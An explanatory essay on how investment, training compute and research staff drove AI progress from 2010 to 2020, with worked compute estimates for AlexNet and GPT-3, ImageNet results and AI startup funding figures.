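# AI investment, compute and research staff from 2010 to 2020, and how they drove progress before AI tools could help

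## What does it mean to say that money, compute and people alone drove AI progress?

Between 2010 and 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) improved quickly at tasks such as recognising photographs, playing board games and writing prose. Over the same years, companies spent far more on AI, the largest systems used far more computing power, and many more people worked in the field. A common account holds that money, computing power and people alone drove the progress, because AI was not yet good enough to help build AI. This account is plausible, but "alone" can mean several things, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

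### How a neural network learns, and what the learning costs

Most of the decade's best-known results came from neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word) through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and a procedure called training finds them. For example, a toy network with one parameter could be trained to double any number it receives. If the parameter starts at 1.5, an input of 4 gives 6 instead of 8. Because the output is too low, training raises the parameter slightly, say to 1.6, and tries another example. After enough rounds, the parameter settles near 2. Training works the same way in real networks, but each round slightly adjusts all of their millions or billions of parameters.

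One addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A single unit in a network that multiplies three inputs by three parameters and adds up the results performs three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) shows how much training compute has grown. The Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 machine that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, needed about 700,000 operations. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, needed an estimated 21 septillion, or 2.1 × 10^25.

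Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as researchers find more efficient methods. If one method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a given accuracy and a later method needs 250, efficiency has doubled twice. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's safety policy, gives an example in which three times the compute, used three times as efficiently, makes a ninefold "effective scaleup".

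Money buys chips and pays salaries, so it is not another factor in this product. Anyone who counts both a dollar of spending and the compute it bought has counted the same thing twice. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, shows how spending relates to compute using figures for recent years from the research group Epoch AI. Spending grows 2.6-fold a year and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so total compute grows about 3.5-fold a year.

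### What AI systems could do in 2010 and in 2020

Image recognition has the cleanest record. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these winners:

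| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system from before deep neural networks | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The classification contest ended in 2017, so there are no official results for 2018 to 2020. The organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2012, but their paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), treats the years as comparable because the size of the task stayed the same.

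AlexNet, the system behind the drop in 2012, was a neural network from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a model with 60 million parameters. The researchers trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), video game chips that can do many multiplications at once, and used a new technique to stop it from memorising its training images. The paper's abstract reports an error of 18.9 percent on the 2010 contest's test images, compared with 28.2 percent for that year's winner, so the changed categories cannot account for the improvement. In the 2012 contest, the runner-up's error was 26.2 percent.

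By early 2015 the best programs had reached the human score. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent, compared with an earlier estimate of 5.1 percent for people. That estimate was based on 1,500 images, and people lost points for reasons such as failing to tell 120 kinds of dog apart or not knowing that a category existed. The paper warns that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

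In 2010, programs for the board game Go could beat professionals only with a head start of several stones. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's leading players. It had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, began with only the rules and random moves, learned by playing against itself, and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Carl Shulman, who has long studied the inputs to AI progress, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that self-play works so well in AlphaZero, a later system of the same family, because the games are better than any human record and the opponent is always equally strong. A learner that always wins or always loses has trouble finding out which of its moves were good.

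Translation and writing changed later in the decade. In 2010, typical translation software pieced sentences together from phrase pairs it had counted in bilingual texts, and programs that generated text became incoherent within a sentence or two. By 2020, one model could do both jobs passably. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters that learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more in English, and the model would continue in French. The examples were part of the text it was continuing and did not change its parameters.

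This way of using a model had barely worked before. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had scored 55 points. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with only an instruction and 85.0 with some examples. Readers asked whether a short news article came from GPT-3 or a person were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such experiments, reports that instructions and practice examples raised people's accuracy only to about 55 percent, although people do better on longer passages. GPT-3 was still poor at judging whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also marked a few of its scores as possibly inflated because the training text may have included test questions.

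### The claim as its proponents put it

Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) makes one of the strongest versions of this claim, arguing that the path to today's systems was "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". Training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with every two years before that, and larger models trained on more data tend to do better even when the algorithms hardly change. GPT-3 fits this description well. Brown and colleagues call their method a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2. They trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size.

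Henshall makes the broader claim that progress is predictable because its three inputs, compute, data and algorithms, all grow predictably. He also reports why Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thinks the growth took off around 2010. Sevilla's explanation is that researchers had expected diminishing returns from bigger models until then, but found that the returns held up.

Shulman told Patel in 2023 that the work of designing new chips and software was "being done by people now", with the help of computer tools. That should be even more true of the years before 2020.

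These three make different claims. A reader could consistently accept Shulman's and reject the one from Our World in Data.

### Three readings of "alone"

The weakest reading, *no AI help*, is that AI systems did no material part of the work of developing AI. The word "material" is needed because engineers have always used software. Shulman gives the example of the fax machine, which may have made office workers, including those at Xerox, 0.1 percent more productive but set off no runaway growth. He looks for a contribution that begins to rival that of the human researchers. AlphaGo Zero is an awkward case for this reading because it produced the kind of training data that human players had previously supplied. But people designed the procedure, and the program did nothing to improve its own design.

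A stronger reading, *human inputs explain the pace*, is that growth in the compute, money, labour and data people supplied accounts for how fast AI improved. This includes progress from new ideas, because more researchers with more machines to experiment on should find more of them. This reading could be false even if AI tools gave no help. For example, the progress might have come from a few people's brilliant ideas, which they would have had just as soon in a field a tenth the size. In that case, the field's growth would not explain the progress.

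The strongest reading, *compute only*, is that bigger training runs alone explain the improvement and new methods hardly mattered. Taken literally, this is false, because people can also improve models by finding better methods. Suppose researchers working without AI tools find a method that reaches last year's accuracy with half the compute. If they then train with the same compute as last year, they get a better model.

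Progress on ImageNet came from better techniques as well as more compute. The number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy fell after 2012, which would not have happened if compute were all that mattered. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* cites two estimates of how fast it fell. OpenAI estimates that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and Epoch AI estimates every 10. Over four years, the slower rate gives an eightfold reduction and the faster one about 28-fold. AlexNet combined faster hardware, a large set of hand-labelled images and new techniques, so its win cannot be credited to hardware alone. More labelled images do not explain the gains that followed either, since the contest's dataset stayed the same from 2012 to 2014 while the winning error fell from 16.4 to 6.7 percent.

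Even GPT-3, the best example for the compute-only reading, used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. People who model AI progress also do not usually attribute all of it to compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software (including data). That is a modelling assumption about later years, so it is weak evidence about the 2010s, but it shows how far the compute-only reading is from common practice.

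These figures do not address a subtler version of the claim that compute drove progress. Shulman pointed out to Patel that some of what looks like software progress depends on hardware. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and some efficiency gains appear only in models too large for anyone to have trained earlier. If most of the good ideas came about this way, compute would be the root cause of progress because it led to those ideas. That would support the human-inputs reading, with compute as the most important input, but it would not support the claim that methods hardly mattered.

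### Why forecasters want a decade without AI help

Forecasters who ask how much AI will speed up its own development need to know how fast AI advanced without that help. Davidson's model of future AI progress, which Open Philanthropy published in a full report, separates the progress that people make with spending on research and hardware from the progress that AI systems add as they take over research tasks. The human contribution has to be estimated from a period when AI's contribution was close to zero, and 2010 to 2020 is the obvious candidate.

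Anthropic's company policy now uses the same comparison. It counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if capabilities advance at twice the rate expected without significant AI contributions, and at twice the fastest rate sustained without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. In the example with a ninefold yearly scaleup, twice the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

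The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. An older version of the policy gave the average for early 2018 to early 2024 as roughly 35-fold a year, which puts the threshold at more than 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, still used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic reworded the passage that April because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. The last years of the old window may also include a little of the AI help that the baseline was supposed to exclude, since in 2023 Patel mentioned claims that programmers at OpenAI were writing code with Copilot, an AI assistant. Including that help would make the baseline too fast and any later speed-up look smaller than it is.

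The pace of progress in the 2010s, before AI tools could help, is not enough on its own to interpret a later acceleration. That pace reflects rapid growth in compute and staff throughout the decade, and if these inputs later grow even faster, progress may speed up with no help from AI. Anthropic also notes that doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. To separate the effect of AI help from the effect of more money, compute and staff, a forecaster has to know how much progress a given increase in those inputs produced before AI could help.

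## How much did training compute grow, and did cheaper chips or bigger budgets pay for it?

Compute is the easiest input to measure, because researchers can usually estimate how many operations a model's training took from its design or the hardware used. Between AlexNet in September 2012 and GPT-3 in May 2020, the training compute of a leading model grew about 660,000-fold. Cheaper chips account for only a factor of about 10. The rest came from developers paying for far more hardware.

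### How to estimate a model's training compute

Developers rarely report how many operations a training run took, so researchers estimate the number. In *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI (2018) used two methods that later researchers also adopted. They either counted the operations in the network or multiplied the hardware's speed by the time it ran.

AlexNet shows how the counting works. To label one image, the network performs about 0.75 billion pairs of operations, each a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as producing the label, so the total is three times the cost of labelling. The network went through its 1.2 million training images 90 times. The count is therefore:

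1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion pairs × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

A petaflop is 10^15 operations, so this is about 490 petaflop. Amodei and Hernandez give 470. They usually write such totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet's training took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

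The hardware method needs no knowledge of the network's design. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed, because they spend time waiting for data. The share they do reach is their utilisation, and Amodei and Hernandez assume 33 percent. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so the estimate is:

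2 cards × 1.58 trillion × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 500 petaflop, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, very close to the count. The methods do not always agree so well. For a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Utilisation is often a guess. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10 percent, so the choice of assumption alone can change an estimate threefold.

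The count is simpler for GPT-3. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward work again triples the total, to six operations. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23.

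The hardware method can only show whether this is plausible, because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gives the type of chip, Nvidia's V100, but not how many OpenAI used or for how long. Microsoft had built OpenAI a cluster with 10,000 graphics chips. If OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, each with a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and they ran at a fifth of that speed, training would have taken about 15 days.

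Training GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. That is a little over 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months.

These estimates cover only the final training run, but developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and tests. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone.

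### Why published growth rates disagree

Amodei and Hernandez drew their trend from about 15 well-known systems. The largest, AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and training compute along the trend doubled every 3.4 months. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI looked at older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

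Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a much larger sample of 123 systems. They chose systems that improved on earlier results and were also important in some other way, for example because more than 1,000 papers had cited them. Their main estimates are:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | all | 21.3 months |
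| 2010 to 2022 | all but the very largest | 5.7 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | the very largest | 9.9 months |

The separate trend for the largest systems starts with AlphaGo, when a few companies began to spend far more on a single model than the rest of the field did. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these systems by eye, then found a statistical threshold that selected the same ones. They say other readings of the data are possible.

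In 2021, Alex Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which seems to contradict OpenAI's trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months over the 31 months between the two, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much.

Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of start and end dates. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems of its time. It comes at the end of OpenAI's period, where it makes the growth look steeper, and at the start of Lyzhov's, where it makes later growth look flatter. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result.

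AlphaGo Zero is also an unusual system to base a trend on. Epoch AI points out that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing games against itself to produce training data. Epoch leaves it and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, out of its preferred trend for the largest models.

OpenAI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute corresponds to roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, about 250 times less, without explaining the change there. It may have left out the self-play games. On the new figure, compute grew only 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The "300,000-fold" and Lyzhov's "1.5 times" therefore both depend on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's compute.

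Even excluding AlphaGo Zero, the training compute of the largest models grew more slowly after 2016. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP according to the same list, 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. That means compute doubled every 3.5 months. GPT-3 came 44 months after GNMT and used 47 times as much compute, which means it doubled about every eight months.

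Epoch AI revised the overall trend in 2024 with three times as many estimates. For 2010 to June 2020, it found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year among all notable models, but 6.9-fold a year among those that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 110,000-fold and 240 million-fold, respectively. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute grew 5.7-fold a year, which is between the two rates.

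The revision also found that growth among the top ten slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018, although the slowdown could have started anytime from late 2016 to mid-2019. Epoch AI's latest figure for all notable models since 2010 is 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months. The estimate of roughly six months has therefore changed little despite much more data. The 3.4-month figure covers only a few large projects over about five years.

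Accounts of the 2022 data also give very different totals. Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time of 5.6 months for all models implies about 26 doublings between 2010 and 2022, or 55 million-fold growth. Epoch AI's own web summary of the study lists 10 billion-fold growth since 2010 alongside a doubling time of five to six months. That growth figure is inconsistent with that doubling time, because growing 10 billion-fold in 12 years requires doubling every 4.3 months.

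The larger total probably compares a small system from 2010 with the largest from the end of the period. The current list runs from 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP for a network from May 2010 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's FLAN 137B in September 2021, a ratio of nearly 6 billion. The 55 million-fold figure comes from a line through the middle of the data, so it better reflects how compute grew for a typical important model. Over just the ten years from 2010 to 2020, the same line gives growth of about 3 million-fold.

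### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A model's training compute is the product of the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the length of the run, and utilisation. The table compares AlexNet with GPT-3, using the assumptions above about GPT-3's hardware.

| | AlexNet | GPT-3 (assumed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000× |
| Top speed of each chip, operations a second | 1.58 trillion | 125 trillion | 79× |
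| Length of run | 5.5 days | 15 days | 2.7× |
| Utilisation | 33% | 20% | 0.6× |

These changes multiply to about 640,000, which matches the earlier ratio apart from rounding. OpenAI may have used fewer chips for longer, such as 5,000 chips for 30 days, which would give the same total. Either way, the number of chips grew far more than any other factor.

Epoch AI measured the same quantities across the largest models from 2018 onwards. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Utilisation rose by about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Most of this period falls after 2020, so these figures are better evidence about the years after GPT-3 than about the 2010s. Longer runs contributed much more in these later years than between AlexNet and GPT-3.

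The chips were first developed for video games. Drawing a scene means doing the same arithmetic for many points on a screen, much as a neural network does for its parameters, so AI researchers could use hardware whose development gamers had largely paid for. Some did this well before AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on machine learning with graphics chips, and in 2009 researchers used such chips to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had. This is one reason Sevilla and colleagues start the era of fast growth in 2010 rather than 2012, although the choice of year hardly affects their results.

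Later in the decade, companies designed chips for neural networks. Google built its tensor processing units (TPUs), and Nvidia added circuits to its V100 chip that multiply blocks of numbers at lower precision. Lower precision means storing each number with fewer digits, which makes the arithmetic faster and usually does little harm to training.

Researchers in 2012 could not have trained something like GPT-3 just by buying 10,000 chips. The usual way to split the work is to give each chip different training examples, have it calculate a change to the parameters, and average the changes from all the chips. The chips have to exchange results after every round, so slow connections leave them idle. The method also has diminishing returns, because averaging over 10,000 examples gives a more reliable adjustment than averaging over 100, but not one 100 times as useful.

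Amodei and Hernandez describe how these limits loosened:

| Years | Typical hardware for a large result | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 graphics chips | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 graphics chips | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | larger groups of chips, including TPUs, with faster connections | up to about 2,000 |

From 2014 to 2016, developers could have bought more chips, but splitting training across more of them brought too little benefit. After that, researchers found ways to train on much larger batches of examples. They also took on projects that divide easily into separate pieces, such as training thousands of candidate networks or playing millions of games of Go.

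GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes even at low precision, and a V100 chip holds at most 32, so OpenAI had to split the model across many chips. Sevilla and colleagues note that this is hard to do efficiently and often takes a dedicated team of engineers. The growth in compute therefore required the methods and staff to use the hardware, as well as the money to buy it.

### How much of the growth came from cheaper chips

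The faster chips also cost more, so the 79-fold rise in speed made arithmetic less than 79 times cheaper. Epoch AI found that price-performance, the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys, doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the fastest graphics chips available at any time.

If chip price-performance doubled every 2 to 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 9 to 16 times as many operations after eight years, slightly longer than the gap between AlexNet and GPT-3. Since training compute grew 660,000-fold, spending on it would have grown about 41,000- to 73,000-fold. Cheaper chips would then account for three or four of the 19 doublings in training compute, and bigger budgets for the other 15 or 16.

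Comparing the actual cards makes the contribution of cheaper chips look even smaller. AlexNet ran on consumer cards that launched at about $500 each, while the V100, a data-centre card, cost around $10,000. At its fast, low-precision setting, the V100 offers about 12.5 billion operations a second per dollar, only four times the 3.2 billion of AlexNet's card. At the 32-bit precision that AlexNet used, the V100's top speed is about 15 trillion operations a second, which is half as many per dollar as the older card.

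Data-centre cards did improve at close to the expected rate. Nvidia's K20, from late 2012, cost about $3,200 and had a top speed of 3.5 trillion operations a second. By the same rough calculation, the V100 at its fast setting delivers 11 times the speed per dollar. But AlexNet's developers had used cheaper consumer cards, so much of this improvement only offset the higher price of data-centre cards. Developers paid that price for more memory and faster connections between chips. On this comparison, cheaper chips accounted for only two of the 19 doublings, and bigger budgets accounted for at least 17.

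Both calculations use top speeds and purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that such figures leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, and that a series at 32-bit precision misses the faster arithmetic of modern training. The full bill is therefore larger, and the standard 32-bit series understates how much cheaper training became, which is why the V100's fast setting makes such a difference above. No reasonable correction changes the main result, because performance per dollar would have had to improve by a factor of 800 to account for even half of the doublings.

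Amodei and Hernandez gave much the same explanation in their 2018 analysis. They wrote that better hardware had helped, but that training compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

### What the largest runs cost

Correct estimates of a training run's cost can differ tenfold, because "cost" can mean the price of buying the hardware, the price of renting it, or the value it loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues mainly use the lost value, plus electricity. They assume a chip loses value as newer chips overtake it, at a rate of about 32 percent a year.

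A developer who buys 1,000 new chips at $10,000 each spends $10 million. At 32 percent a year, the chips lose about $265,000 of their value over a 30-day training run. The developer can reuse the chips afterward, so that loss is closer to the cost of the run than the purchase price is. But only a developer who can find the $10 million can do the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, the most expensive publicly announced run in their study, cost $800 million to buy, and that its use and electricity for the run cost $40 million.

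Across 41 of the largest models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, the cost of a training run grew 2.4-fold a year. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. By the study's estimate, chip performance per dollar improved 1.38-fold a year. Together, higher spending and cheaper chips would raise compute about 3.3-fold a year, and spending would account for about three-quarters of that growth. Cheaper chips contributed a larger share than they did between AlexNet and GPT-3, partly because the largest developers had already moved to data-centre hardware.

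Cost estimates for individual systems in the 2010s are much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues collected figures of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These estimates define cost differently, so it is misleading to conclude from them that GPT-3, which used the most compute, was the cheapest of the three. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $35 million at the price Google charged the public for TPUs, but only about $3 million at Google's likely internal cost. The GPT-3 figure is based on the rental price of V100s, according to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* (2020), and covers only the final training run.

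Even this cost was enough to stop OpenAI from retraining GPT-3 after it found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text. Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining the model would cost too much.

Staff, like hardware, were a large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost, including experiments and salaries, for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of it, if company shares count as pay, and electricity for only 2 to 6 percent. The salary estimates are rough because the researchers had to guess how much of their time the people listed on each paper had spent on the model.

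### Did the trend become unaffordable?

In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, research fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, drew more sceptical conclusions from the same data.

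Carey argued that rising costs would limit the trend to at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might stop sooner. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while a unit of compute became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, including its preliminary experiments, cost about $10 million. From there, the cost would reach $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent each year on all research and development, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. In five to six years it would reach $200 billion, which was 1 percent of the US economy and about the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. If specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer.

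The 3.4-month doubling trend stopped much sooner. Had it continued, a model in March 2023 would have used about 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used nearly 2,000 petaflop/s-days in 2017. GPT-3 added at most one doubling to that, when staying on the trend would have taken nine. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* still counted GPT-3 as on the trend because it had used thousands of petaflop/s-days.

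Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before spending reached the argument's $20 billion ceiling. GPT-3 cost an estimated few million dollars, thousands of times less. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that experiments could grow quickly until about 2018 by using more of the hardware already available to researchers, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes, including the difficulty of engineering such clusters, budget limits, and secret models missing from the data. They also mention the chip shortage that began in 2020, but that was too late to explain a slowdown that began around 2018.

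Budgets kept rising after the slowdown. Cottier and colleagues calculated that if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. A year at that pace would cost twice Carey's ceiling for a private company, but that ceiling was for a single experiment, while Anthropic's spending also covers its other research and running its models for customers. Training runs are still smaller than the old trend implied. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 million petaflop/s-days. Carey calculated that the trend would pass 13 million petaflop/s-days in early 2022.

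In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that if compute had grown faster than people thought, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase in compute brings and how long progress could continue at the same pace. Observers of other fields usually interpret such data this way. For example, when drug companies spend exponentially more but discover new drugs at only a steady rate, people take it as a bad sign.

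*On AI and Compute* (2019) replied that Garfinkel's reading assumes people already know how capable AI systems are. If they had underestimated the systems as well as the compute, the return on compute might be as high as they thought. It still accepted his reading as the natural default, and basic arithmetic supports it. Training compute doubled 19 times from AlexNet to GPT-3, while Moore's law alone would have supplied about four doublings. Anyone who had credited the progress over that period to four doublings was overestimating the effect of each one.

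Garfinkel's prediction that progress would slow was less accurate, at least for language. The data cover only the projects that used the most compute, as Garfinkel noted, and language models used far less than those projects in 2018. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, released only 15 months earlier, and 17,000 times as much as the first GPT from June 2018. Compute for language models could therefore grow faster than ever while the overall record hardly rose, because OpenAI was scaling language models up to a level of compute that DeepMind had already used for games. This catch-up ended around the middle of 2020, when language models matched the largest systems of any kind. Epoch AI finds that compute for the largest language models has since grown about fivefold a year, roughly half as fast as before.

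## How much money went into AI, and did it come before or after the results?

Between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020, the cost of the largest training runs rose by a factor of tens of thousands. The laboratories behind the leading systems relied on a few technology companies and wealthy donors for money. The decade's early breakthroughs came before nearly all of this money, but the later ones depended on it. AI startups received much larger sums, and their yearly funding grew about 30-fold between 2010 and 2018. This boom is usually cited as evidence of where the money came from, but most of the startups were selling products.

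### Funding for AI startups

The standard figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) lists $1.3 billion of investment in AI startups in 2010 and $40.4 billion in 2018. It gives the average growth as "over 48%" a year, but a 31-fold increase over eight years works out to 54 percent a year. At 48 percent, investment would have reached only about $30 billion in 2018.

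The report does not explain how the 48 percent figure was calculated, and the most likely errors do not produce it. Spreading the growth over nine years instead of eight gives 46.5 percent. A simple average of each year's growth would be at least 54 percent, because it is never lower than the compound rate. "Over 48%" is technically true, but 54 percent is the better figure to use.

The AI Index found AI companies by using software to search 1.8 million company profiles for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and counted only those that had raised more than $400,000. A match shows how a company described itself, which may differ from what it built. The Index's 2019 edition, from Stanford HAI, acknowledges that there is no standard way to label AI investment, and that the label can cover companies that only use AI or have nothing to do with it. This method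 probably exaggerates the growth in AI investment, because by 2018 a startup had good reason to put "AI" in its description, while one that had closed in 2012 could not add it later.

Later editions extend the series to 2020 but change the method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) kept the $400,000 minimum and doubled the number of profiles. It gives $36.6 billion for 2018, almost $4 billion less than the earlier edition's figure, then $38.7 billion for 2019 and $42.2 billion for 2020. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) raised the minimum to $1.5 million and searched more than 6 million profiles. Its figure for 2020 is $46 billion, which is higher even though raising the minimum should lower the total, presumably because the larger database contained more deals.

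Comparing the 2010 figure with either 2020 figure, startup funding grew 32- to 35-fold over the decade, or about 42 percent a year. Most of that growth came before 2019. According to the 2021 edition, funding rose 59 percent in 2018 but only 5.7 percent in 2019 and 9.3 percent in 2020. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in those last two years, so startup funding is a poor guide to how fast the leading systems were improving.

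The AI Index also publishes a broader total that adds company takeovers, share offerings and minority stakes. The editions disagree about it so much that it is hardly usable for precise comparisons:

| Edition | Total for 2019 | Total for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over $70 billion, with the year incomplete | – |
| 2021 | $48.9 billion | $67.9 billion |
| 2026 | $103.3 billion | $221.9 billion |

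Totals for AI investment depend heavily on which deals count as AI. The 2019 edition of the AI Index included the share offering of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which raised about $25 billion in 2014. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives only $19 billion for all deals that year, so it must exclude Alibaba. The 2021 edition's examples of large AI deals in 2020 are Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment, and Capgemini's purchase of Altran, an engineering consultancy. Mellanox alone cost about $7 billion, a tenth of that edition's total.

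All of these series also leave out large technology companies' spending on their own research. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which adjusts the latest series for inflation, states that it excludes listed companies and all internal spending on research or infrastructure. This is a serious omission for the 2010s, because Google, Microsoft and Facebook did much of the leading research in-house.

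### What the startup money paid for

Self-driving cars took the largest share of startup funding in the 2019 edition, with $7.7 billion, or 9.9 percent. The text gives the period as "over the last year", but a note under the chart gives it as January 2018 to October 2019. The totals support the note, because $7.7 billion is 9.9 percent of about $78 billion, which matches the $40.4 billion for 2018 plus the $37.4 billion that startups had raised in 2019 by early November.

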